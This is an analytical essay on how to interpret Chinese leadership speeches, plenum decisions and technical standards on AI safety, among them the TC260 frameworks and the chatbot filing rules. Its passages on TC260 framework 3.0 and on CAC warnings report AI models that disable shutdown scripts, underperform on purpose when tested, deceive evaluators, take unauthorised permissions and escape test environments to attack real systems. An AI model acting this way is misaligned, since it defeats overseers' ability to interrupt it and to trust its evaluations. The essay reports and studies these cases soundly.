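| Top leaders | Xi's July 2026 speech; Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden on AI and nuclear weapons; Premier Li Qiang in Shanghai, 2025; Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos, 2025 | 4 |
| Government and Foreign Ministry | Global AI Governance Initiative and its 2025 follow-up; Bletchley Declaration; Ambassador Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council, 2023 | 3 |
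| Technical committee | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 1 |
| Scholars and their institutions | CnAISDA; two items on the scientist Yi Zeng; a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders; an article by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University | 5 |

None of the 13 items is a Central Committee decision, a Politburo readout or a binding ministry rule. The only State Council document is the 2017 AI plan, which MIRI cites in a footnote to its opening sentence.

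Eleven items come from diplomacy, international meetings, or publications and campaigns with a largely foreign audience. TC260's framework is mainly for Chinese developers and regulators, and the item on CnAISDA is mixed. Although Xi and Li spoke in Shanghai, and Chinese media reported Xi's words at home, each spoke at an international conference.

The April 2026 version of MIRI's memo had 11 items. One was a passage from *The Economist* about the Party's 2024 Third Plenum, which called for monitoring of AI safety. This was the only item about a Central Committee text. The October version leaves it out and adds Xi's July speech, TC260's framework and the Sanders panel. It also corrects the founding date of CnAISDA from June to February 2025.

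Sorting the items strengthens MIRI's case in one respect, because Xi, Li and Ding all called for international rules or coordination, and Godwin and Miller say leaders' foreign policy statements normally reflect a consensus. MIRI's claim is about China's willingness to engage with other countries, so statements to foreigners are also reasonable evidence for it.

However, the sorting gives much less support to the idea that Chinese leaders fear human extinction. Every mention of extinction, superintelligence or existential risk in the memo comes from the scholars' items, including those on Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao. TC260's framework discusses recursive self-improvement and models that resist shutdown, but it is not binding. Of the four leaders' items, only Xi's speech mentions loss of control. None contains a promise to slow AI development, and the most definite commitment is about nuclear weapons.

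The leaders' exact words are also somewhat uncertain. MIRI takes Xi's speech from an official Chinese source, but it relies on C-SPAN for Ding, Reuters for Li and Politico for the agreement with Biden. Godwin and Miller consider leaders' statements in foreign media authoritative but advise caution, because Chinese officials have not checked the wording or translation. An analyst would want the official Chinese text before giving much weight to Ding's phrase "reckless competition".

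The scholars' statements are still informative. For Yi Zeng's warning to the Security Council about human extinction from AI, MIRI cites *Global Times*, which published his remarks in 2023. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, quoted in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017), argues that non-authoritative media show "the bounds of acceptable policy debate in China". On that reasoning, the authorities were willing to let a state-run newspaper discuss the risk, whether or not they agreed with Zeng.

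### Vague orders and specific rules

The most authoritative texts are often the least specific about what anyone should do. *Ambiguity and Clarity in China’s Adaptive Policy Communication* (Ang, 2023) sorts directives from the Central Committee and the State Council by colour. Black directives clearly permit officials to do something, red ones clearly forbid it, and grey ones leave unclear what is allowed, which encourages flexibility and experiments. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is an open collection of central directives marked with a five-colour version of this scheme.

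If Ang is right, leaders may keep the language of a high-ranking text vague because they are waiting to see what works, so vagueness does not show that they are indifferent or insincere. But her findings also count against OODA Loop's claim that China's command system ensures that intentions become action, because local officials first have to decide what a grey directive means. A company cannot tell from Xi's call for measures to "forestall loss of control" which tests to run or when to stop a training run.

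Lower-ranking texts can be much more specific. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes measures that require universities, research institutes and companies developing AI to set up ethics committees and to send high-risk projects, such as highly automated decision-making, to a government-led expert review. Outsiders can check whether they comply. The best evidence is often a leader's general instruction together with a specific rule that cites it and turns it into a duty.

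Analysts who want to predict new rules often start with sources that carry even less official weight. An article published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, describes how researchers have moved "further up the policy supply chain" to the academics, companies and think tanks that shape AI rules before the government issues them. A scholar's proposal may therefore be a better guide to the next regulation than a leader's slogan, even though it commits the state to nothing. But analysts can't easily tell in advance which proposals officials will adopt.

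The ranking also covers only what the Party chooses to make public. Miller distinguishes public media, which announce and explain decisions, from restricted internal publications, where officials and experts can disagree more openly. Chinese officials could be arguing about loss of control in those publications while the public texts look unanimous. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics* makes the related objection that researchers cannot interview Chinese leaders or read the minutes of their meetings, and have to work from scripted speeches and newspaper pronouncements. A high-ranking text is therefore good evidence of the official position, but much weaker evidence of what Xi privately believes about AI.

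### Foreign and domestic versions

A single speech can also give different impressions at home and abroad. The official English version of Xi's July 2026 speech, for example, leaves out the equal weight he gave to development and *anquan*. Wang's main case study is a closely related *tifa*, the "integrated approach to development and security", which Party leaders at first resisted and later endorsed. Chinese officials would probably have heard a familiar instruction to pursue both aims, whereas a foreigner reading the English could take the sentence as a special commitment to safety.

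Texts written for foreigners can also matter inside China. China's 2024 plan for AI standards, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, lists the Global AI Governance Initiative among the policies it puts into practice, even though the initiative looks like pure diplomacy and MIRI attributes it to the Foreign Ministry. The reference may be only a show of loyalty, so an analyst would still need to check whether the resulting standards require anything that the initiative called for.

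## Three leadership texts and the competing readings of them

China's top leaders rarely give the risks of AI more than a paragraph, and they take much of the wording from earlier documents. Analysts use several methods to interpret these short passages. They compare them with older versions to see what changed, and they read each sentence in context, as they do with an ambiguous word. They also look for the explanations that the Party publishes for its own officials, and ask what the leaders left out that someone worried about dangerous AI would have mentioned.

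These methods can give conflicting answers. Specialists who applied them have disagreed about how to read a Central Committee decision of July 2024, a Politburo session of April 2025 and a speech by Xi in July 2026.

### The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

The Central Committee traditionally announces economic reforms at its third plenum. The July 2024 decision runs to 50 pages and contains some 300 measures, which the Party wants to complete by 2029. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, by ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise, lists four mentions of AI in the decision. The Party includes AI among the industries it will support and among the subjects for cooperation with other countries. It also promises better "mechanisms for developing and managing" generative AI, in a section on cyberspace and public opinion. Foreign analysts argue about the remaining mention, the twelve-character clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度.

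In the official English translation on the Beijing Municipal Government's website, the leaders pledge to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official translators added "to ensure", which makes the clause sound like a promise of a result. The literal version only names a system the state will set up, although "regulation" suggests binding rules more strongly than "oversight" does.

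Sheehan ruled out content control because the clause appears among threats to public safety. Paragraph 51 of the decision covers emergencies and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards, and ends with a sentence on both cybersecurity and AI. That pairing makes the clause's position less useful for deciding whether it refers to runaway AI or hacking.

The official explanations did not settle the matter. Sheehan found that one explainer covered jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations" but left out the dangers of frontier AI, while an opinion article in *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. On 12 August Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, told Xinhua what the decision meant for his agency's work. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he spoke first of building up Chinese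 models and computing power, then of guiding the use of AI, and finally of maintaining safety/security "bottom lines" through standards.

The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024) gave the boldest reading. It called the decision Xi's clearest signal yet that he took seriously the concerns of "doomers", people who think AI could wipe out humanity. It cited the items listed alongside the clause, and a letter in which Xi had praised Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who ranks AI above nuclear weapons as a threat to human existence. Its best evidence was a study guide for Party officials. According to the guide, AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must always be controllable. The guide also said that regulation should come before harm occurs and that China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

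The guide is stronger evidence than the clause itself, but it has limits. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in *AI Policy in China* that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee co-edited the official study materials. The Economist wrote more cautiously that Xi "is said to have" edited the guide. Even if he did, an editor's credit on a book about an entire reform programme is weak evidence that he carefully considered the sentences on AI. Excerpts at Interpret: China, a translation project of the think tank CSIS, show that one such book, "100 Questions", covers subjects from military reform to demographic change. The line about uninhibited growth could therefore be a general remark about the economy, and The Economist quotes it without the surrounding sentences. The line about the fate of mankind certainly concerns AI, but it could refer to the technology's promise as well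 as its dangers.

The magazine's reporting also describes more disagreement than its headline suggests. It found that most of China's security officials considered falling behind America a bigger risk than unsafe AI, that the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development, and that these disagreements had pushed a national AI law off the government's agenda for the year.

Sheehan's reading became more guarded over time. His first reaction on social media, which Bit Wise quotes, was that the clause was the clearest sign so far that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership. "Big deal, imho," he added. By late August, after reading the explainers, he called the picture mixed because the leaders seemed to see AI as a possible large-scale threat to the public and to be planning some action, but he could not tell which threat or what action. In a September interview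 in Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), he added that some of the explainers used terms that Chinese officials had previously reserved for large industrial accidents. When asked how well the top leaders understood AI, he said "we don't really know".

The China Media Project (2024) looked for the meaning in the first draft of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out seven weeks after the decision. TC260 did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, but it listed this possibility last, after many more ordinary risks such as crime, leaked state secrets and false answers. The China Media Project also traced the idea of a supervision system for AI safety to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, nine months before the decision, though The Economist was right that no plenum had called for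 such a system before.

Sheehan's reading fits the evidence best. In the decision, the Central Committee placed AI among the hazards that the state must protect the public from, which neither Xi's 2018 remarks nor the early regulations had done. The further conclusion that Xi fears human extinction depends on a generous interpretation of the study guide.

### The Politburo study session of April 2025

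An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk describes how the Politburo's study sessions are prepared. Party staff choose an expert on a subject the general secretary considers important, and they work with the expert on the lecture until it suits the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three rehearsals. By the time the Politburo meets, the leader has normally made up his mind, and the session spreads his view through the system. A session may still lead to action, as in 2021, when the industry ministry quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain.

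Xinhua's summary of the April 2025 session has six paragraphs on what Xi said. Four are mainly about building and using AI, one is about risk, and one is about international cooperation. The headline mentions self-reliance, applications and "orderly development". Analysts in DigiChina's forum on the session gave these parts very different weight.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since the previous session in 2018, even though AI had been transformed. According to the summary of his remarks, Xi did not mention generative AI, language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. Toner's best supporting evidence is the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, who works on computer vision and pattern recognition and, as Concordia AI notes, has rarely discussed large models in public. If the leadership had wanted to hear about the dangers of frontier AI, it could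 have invited any of several better-known specialists. Toner sensibly concludes only that the Politburo did not want to put the newer issues at the centre, at least before an outside audience, since China's many new rules on generative AI prove that officials knew about them.

Zheng's background can also support the opposite view. The ChinaTalk contributor found that Zheng had warned that technology can "cause disasters for humanity", and that Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI. Both of the experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI thus took its dangers seriously, but Gao's paper came out three years after his lecture, so it can hardly explain why the Party chose him.

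Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment described Xi's remarks on risk as the Chinese leader's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He had good grounds, since Chinese leaders had not called the risks of AI "unprecedented" before, and Xi's call for warning and emergency systems was unusually specific. Singer also concluded that regulation was imminent and that the scientists behind CnAISDA were gaining influence. Two months later, he and his co-authors made the second claim more cautiously, writing for Carnegie that the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking.

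Part of the evidence for that influence is Xi's description of AI as a "global public good", which Singer thought Xi had borrowed from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued in Venice in 2024. The ChinaTalk contributor noticed two problems with this reading. First, Xi's Chinese phrase was 国际公共产品, an *international* public good, which Xinhua's English service had mistranslated as "global". Second, the scientists meant that safety research benefits everyone, whereas Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a paragraph about helping developing countries acquire it.

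The words "early warning" might also have come from CnAISDA, which had spoken of setting early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethics guidelines and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. The Third Plenum decision's paragraph on public security also calls for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" against biological hazards. Xi's drafters could have taken the words from any official who dealt with emergencies. That weakens the case for CnAISDA's influence, but it helps Sheehan's reading of the plenum, because the leaders were now discussing AI in the language they used for disasters.

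Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi's remarks amplified China's existing position on AI safety without changing its direction. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed frontier risks, since Chinese standards bodies and security experts were already writing about them. They also doubted that the session would speed up new rules, because the standards bodies already had detailed work plans.

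Two other contributors said little about risk. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, took the emphasis on applications to mean that China hoped to win its competition with the United States by using AI widely, and that the state would support the market instead of picking a few champions to build AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society concentrated on Xi's call for home-grown chips and software. He thought the existential threat on the leaders' minds was falling behind while American export controls tightened, and he summed up the session as "game on for AI supremacy". The headline and most of the summary support both readings. Neither conflicts with Singer's main point, since a government can want more AI and also worry more about it.

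Later official wording favours Wagner and Zhou's reading. The Central Committee's proposal for the 2026–2030 plan repeated Xi's list of laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines almost word for word, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*. This administrative language had become a standard formula, but the proposal's passage on AI governance did not describe any risk as "unprecedented", the most alarming word in Xi's remarks.

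### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in July 2026. Premier Li Qiang had given the main speech the year before, so the change of speaker alone gave the message more authority. The full text of Xi's speech is public in Chinese and English, so analysts can avoid the guesswork that a Politburo summary requires.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi made four proposals, on innovation, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. In the second, he called AI a "trusted tool for humanity", asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always be under human control. In the same paragraph he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American restrictions on technology. In the official English version of his closing remarks,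 he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese version, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against losing control of it. The English weakens this link between speed and precaution. Xi's reasoning here is close to that of people who want AI to slow down, but he asked for better precautions and did not suggest slower progress.

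Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina, considers the words "loss of control" the most interesting new element. Xi had given a similar warning in January 2026, at a study session on future technologies in general. In July he gave his first known warning about loss of control over AI in particular, and did so in public. But Arcesati doubts that he shares Western researchers' concern about keeping AI aligned with human values. She cites reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. In July she could not tell whether such a step would come from fear of what the models might do or fear of losing know-how to foreigners.

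Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, was more impressed by the position of the risk paragraph. Safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI. It was the fifth of six paragraphs in the April 2025 summary, but the second of four proposals in Shanghai. The Shanghai order may reflect the occasion, since the host of a meeting on AI governance can hardly leave risk until last, but Lu notes that Xi had also given AI safety more substantial attention a few days earlier, at a national conference on science and technology. She attributes the shift to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as somebody else's problem. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, a government that wants to lead internationally has to show that it takes those dangers seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is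 strategic or opportunistic.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China focused less on loss of control than on what companies should expect. She noted Xi's calls for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency response, and predicted more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what developers may publish. Her prediction may be right, but these calls are weak evidence for it, because Xi had made them in nearly the same words fifteen months earlier. Her more original observation is that Xi encouraged open-source AI even though the risks of open release grow as models become more powerful. Because a developer cannot take back a published model, Xi would probably have been more reserved about open release if fear of losing control had outweighed every other consideration.

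Selective quotation can make Xi sound more alarmed than he did in the speech. In the July 2026 version of its memo, MIRI introduced his words by writing that he had warned "AI could escape human control". Xi had asked for measures against loss of control, which implies that it could happen, but he did not describe AI escaping. The October version drops this introduction. Both versions combine, within a few lines, the warning from the end of the speech, a phrase about global governance from the fourth proposal and the passage on monitoring from the second. In the speech, these passages were separated by remarks on economic growth, culture and aid.

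Toner's 2025 test of looking for what is missing gives much the same result for this speech. Xi did not mention language models, AGI or superintelligence, but he did speak of "thinking machines" and loss of control. Chinese leaders can evidently raise the risk of losing control without using Silicon Valley's terms, so the absence of those terms in 2025 was weaker evidence that they were unconcerned than it may have seemed.

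The commentary that followed in Chinese media also used a broad idea of risk. At the end of July, *People's Daily* interviewed Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who helps lead CnAISDA, under a headline about what people should do when AI challenges human agency (translated in the newsletter Pekingnology, 2026). The headline fits Arcesati's suggestion that the Party's idea of human control includes people's ability to judge and decide for themselves.

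### A speech for developing countries?

Johanna Costigan of DigiChina sees the speech and the documents issued around it mainly as an appeal to countries outside the West. The AI cooperation plan from the economic planners promised "global public scientific goods to the Global South", and the CAC's initiative on AI agents had a section on respecting different models of governance. Costigan expects American policymakers to dismiss Xi's lines about cultural diversity, but he was not speaking to them. Most governments have no frontier AI company at home and mainly fear being excluded from the new economy.

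The firm promises in the speech support her reading. Xi promised that over five years developing countries would receive 5,000 places on training programmes, a weather-warning system for 30 countries, and application centres for six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He gave no number, date or institution for preventing loss of control.

Xi also celebrated the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), saying it answers "the call of the Global South". China had proposed the organisation at the previous year's conference, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members, which signed the agreement the day before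 Xi spoke. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which adds that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America and that WAICO had yet to settle its leadership.

Analysts mostly describe WAICO as a competitive move. Schaefer calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of drawing developing countries towards Chinese AI products. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, which achieved little, but she wants to see broader membership before she believes in it. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges Xi's call for human control, then argues that Beijing and Washington were making the same mistake, focusing on who may have AI models and too little on what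 the models do.

Xi's speech contains some useful information, though some commentators would disregard it altogether. It showed that China still favoured open models, despite speculation to the contrary, and its offers to poorer countries are specific enough for others to check. A column in The Economist, *America’s quest for AI dominance is scary. China is not the solution*, went too far when it joked before the conference that a pop song would be about as useful a guide to China's real ambitions as an official speech.

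The aim of courting developing countries explains the training places and the weather system well. It explains the warning about loss of control less well, because governments that want cheap access to AI have no obvious reason to demand one. Lu's account partly explains the warning. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI in 2025, and a country that hopes to lead global governance would want to satisfy people like them. But a leader who had become worried about the systems his country's companies were building would naturally use the same words. We can't tell these motives apart from the speech alone, and Xi may well have had both.

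### "Always under human control", 2021 to 2026

One phrase in the speech had first appeared five years earlier, in September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry published six ethical norms for AI. Sheehan regards the phrase as the first hint that concern about frontier AI had entered Chinese policy, but he stresses that a single ministry's soft law did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

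The phrase gained much more authority in October 2023, when Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of the principles that China wants the world to adopt. The initiative also supported an international institution to govern AI within the United Nations framework, as MIRI quotes it, and encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks. Since then, Xi and the premier have both used the same or similar wording.

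| Date | Speaker or issuer | Wording in English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee, Ethical Norms | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Sheehan |
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun, UN Security Council | "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" | MIRI |
| October 2023 | Xi, Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Sheehan |
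| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang, World AI Conference | "it should be under human control" | Pandaily |
| July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | Xi |

The repetition shows that human control is an approved and stable position. The phrase predates ChatGPT, so Beijing did not invent it for the diplomacy of 2026 or in response to any particular American model. A ministry's advisers used it before the general secretary did, and now that he has used it, officials below him can cite it when they propose a rule or a research project.

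The use of the same words in 2021 and 2026 does not show that the leaders have grown more worried. The five appearances are also not five independent pieces of evidence. Once Xi had adopted the phrase, it was a *tifa* like any other, and outsiders could learn little about the premier's own opinion from his use of it. Analysts can learn more from a departure from the formula, such as Xi's new warning about loss of control in 2026, than from the familiar words about human control earlier in the same speech. They would also have good reason to take notice if the leaders ever dropped those words.

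Repeating the phrase also doesn't show whether anyone has acted on it. In Shanghai, Xi listed what China had done internationally since he proposed the initiative: a UN resolution and an action plan on building AI capacity in other countries, a programme for cooperation on applications, and WAICO. Judging by their titles, all four are about spreading AI or cooperating on it. He named no measure for keeping AI under human control.

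## Political control and loss of control in China's rules and standards

Xi left regulators to decide what companies must do, and the tests they have made compulsory so far mostly concern what chatbots say. Alex Colville of the China Media Project explains that a company must file its model with the CAC and meet the agency's standards before it can legally launch a chatbot in China. Chinese officials and standard-setters also warn about AI that deceives its testers or escapes human control, but mostly in documents that companies are free to ignore. Analysts disagree over whether "AI safety" means the same thing in China as abroad, largely because some treat the compulsory tests as the better guide to policy and others the non-binding warnings.

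### Filing a chatbot

The legal basis for the tests is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. According to Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, the regulation requires every public product to uphold "core socialist values" and bans output that incites people to undermine national sovereignty or harms the country's image. The values are twelve terms the Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. AI rules use the phrase mainly as a heading for content the Party forbids. Sacks writes that officials review products before release mainly to check compliance with the content rules.

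The details are in the Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Services, in force since 1 November 2025. China classes this as a recommended standard, but in practice a company has to follow it if it wants the CAC to accept its filing. The developer has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every type of output and language the service supports, and update it at least monthly. It then puts the questions to its own model and checks whether the answers are "safe".

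The standard lists 31 risks that developers must guard against. The first group is violations of core socialist values, including "undermining national unity and social stability", promoting extremism and endangering national security. In the draft that CSET translated, the later groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Colville accepts that some of the 31 match international practice.

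Colville also found a set of sample questions that shows how broadly testers can interpret the political risks. One of the main bodies behind the standard helped write the set, which its sellers marketed as a supplement. In these questions, calls for human rights can threaten state power, academic research can amount to extremism, and bad foreign opinion of China can endanger national security. He then asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some but also praised the government's work. Three answers to one question are a small sample, but they suggest the political requirements affect the finished products, even for users who write in English.

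The standard deals with current harms, as Concordia AI noted, so a developer could meet it without checking whether its model would resist shutdown.

Some binding rules have little to do with politics. A new regulation on companion chatbots is meant to prevent self-harm and suicide among users. When Sacks visited China in the summer of 2026, many technology companies told her they were worried about complying with it, and some had removed their products from app stores. In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that the makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for injuries and property damage. A foreign safety researcher would recognise both as protections for the public, although they deal with ordinary harms and not with runaway AI.

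A text can also be binding without requiring anything definite of companies. Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, directs the state to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment" and safety supervision of AI. The same sentence, as quoted in People's Daily, also directs the state to support algorithms, training data and computing power. The law ranks far above the chatbot standard, but this sentence instructs the government and contains no requirement that a developer could test a system against.

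### Three editions of the TC260 framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives far more space to the dangers that concern foreign safety researchers. According to The Straits Times, the framework's first edition, in September 2024, contained China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control, in which AI replicates itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

The September 2025 edition added a possible cause, a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence. TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

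By September 2026, TC260 was describing things that models had already done. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities, refuse instructions, or take permissions and outside resources without authorisation to finish a task. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue working, models that performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI systems and to trust the results of safety evaluations.

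TC260's framework lists deception among the "inherent" risks of models, next to false answers and attacks through malicious prompts. It still lists escape from human control among the derivative risks to society. An engineer who uses the framework as a checklist will therefore encounter deception as a fault in current models before reaching any scenario about the future.

In the preface, TC260 addresses recursive self-improvement, writing that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress as models optimise and improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The preface only describes a trend, but in the section on principles TC260 goes a little further, calling for research into internationally agreed norms on catastrophic AI risks and for prompt measures against dangers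 to human survival.

TC260 does not name the companies behind its examples, but the break-in resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chinese officials lose little by warning about American models, though Chinese models pose the same danger. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British government test environment in August.

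In the framework, TC260 also lists unlawful output among the results of attacks on models. It counts export controls by "individual countries", a familiar Chinese grievance, as a risk to the supply of chips and software. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot audit them, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix every copy.

Companies do not have to follow the framework. But Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies could win customers' trust by following it. His first argument seems more persuasive, because a company that depends on the CAC's approval has good reason to learn what the agency's experts worry about.

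### AI agents and the September risk report

In the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the CAC and two other agencies ask developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They also say users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. The agencies list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and security flaws, so the phrase is weak evidence of concern about very powerful AI.

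The guidelines are a policy rather than a regulation, but China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. If China adopts the standard, companies will have to comply whether or not their product needs a filing.

A report on frontier AI risks followed in September. Sacks describes it as linked to the CAC and writes that a reader could easily take it for an American or European memo on AI safety. It covers risks from attacks on energy, transport and health care to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. Its recommendations include evaluating systems before deployment and monitoring them afterward. Sacks does not explain how close the link to the CAC is. A report that the agency commissioned would be much better evidence of its thinking than one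 that it merely allowed an affiliated body to publish.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a separate report from November, defines catastrophic risk in terms of loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous abilities. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and contributors to the report came from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the think tank CAICT. Where the consequences could be hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to keep the option of shutting a system down. But they consider misuse, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing. They also state that their conclusions do not represent the position of any country, so it would be misleading to quote the report as Chinese policy.

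On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of a cybersecurity bureau at the CAC, gave a similar warning on the government's behalf, listing five AI risks at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. The second included "extreme loss of control" (极端失控), according to CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang cited recent cases in which agents had escaped from test environments and attacked real systems, and called for a high degree of vigilance. Global Times' English report, *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, mentions models "losing control" but omits "extreme" and the call for vigilance. A warning meant mainly to impress foreigners would probably be stronger in English than in Chinese.

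### How far the concerns overlap

Colville wrote his 2025 critique to counter a belief he saw spreading in the West. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Scott Singer had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards between Chinese and American developers, based on a pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville replies that 10 of the 17 signatories also contributed to the chatbot standard, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He infers that the signatories probably understood "AI safety" as a Party-led project that puts political security first.

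The overlap in personnel shows that the companies knew what the state would require of them, but not that they meant censorship whenever they spoke of safety. Engineers who write tests for forbidden topics can also worry about models that deceive people. Colville's other objection is harder to answer. He notes that some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments manipulate information as a catastrophic risk in itself. On this view, a Chinese model that passes its safety test perfectly may add to that risk.

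Sheehan and Singer claim less than Clark does. Sheehan argues that the ambiguous term *anquan* has begun to include the concerns of foreign researchers, including existential risk, while keeping its older political meaning. The three editions of the framework support his argument, since each describes loss of control in more detail than the last. Singer's claim of a "consensus" is less well supported, because two groups that list the same dangers may not be willing to give up the same things to avoid them.

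The same difficulty affects the most systematic comparison, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Its authors coded passages from 44 American and Chinese documents by the risks they mentioned, and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. One of their examples of agreement on transparency is a February 2024 TC260 document on generative AI, which requires companies to disclose information about their models. That document was the forerunner of the standard that Colville criticises. Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether each country recognises a risk, while Colville asked which risks take priority, so the same rules can support both conclusions.

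Their findings are also dated. They collected the documents in April 2024, five months before the first TC260 framework, and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump later rescinded. More recent texts would probably show more attention to loss of control from China, and perhaps less from the American government.

Kyle Chan, who researches Chinese technology policy, thinks the two countries have different but overlapping worries. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese policymakers mainly worry about deepfakes of leaders, forbidden statements about Taiwan or Tiananmen, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Party. He sees limited signs of growing concern about cyberattacks and runaway AI, including Wang's warning. He writes that Chinese companies expect AI that rapidly improves itself to be a long way off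 because they have little computing power, and that policymakers seem to agree.

TC260's preface is some evidence against that last point. It came out four days before Chan's essay appeared in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, and it describes recursive self-improvement as a trend that has already begun. But a technical committee can worry about something the Politburo regards as remote, and the preface gives no date for a crisis. Chan's order of priorities also fits the compulsory tests well.

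In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee sees the main tension as one between control and speed. This is a useful correction to an argument otherwise about which dangers officials fear, because every new test also delays a product the government wants companies to sell.

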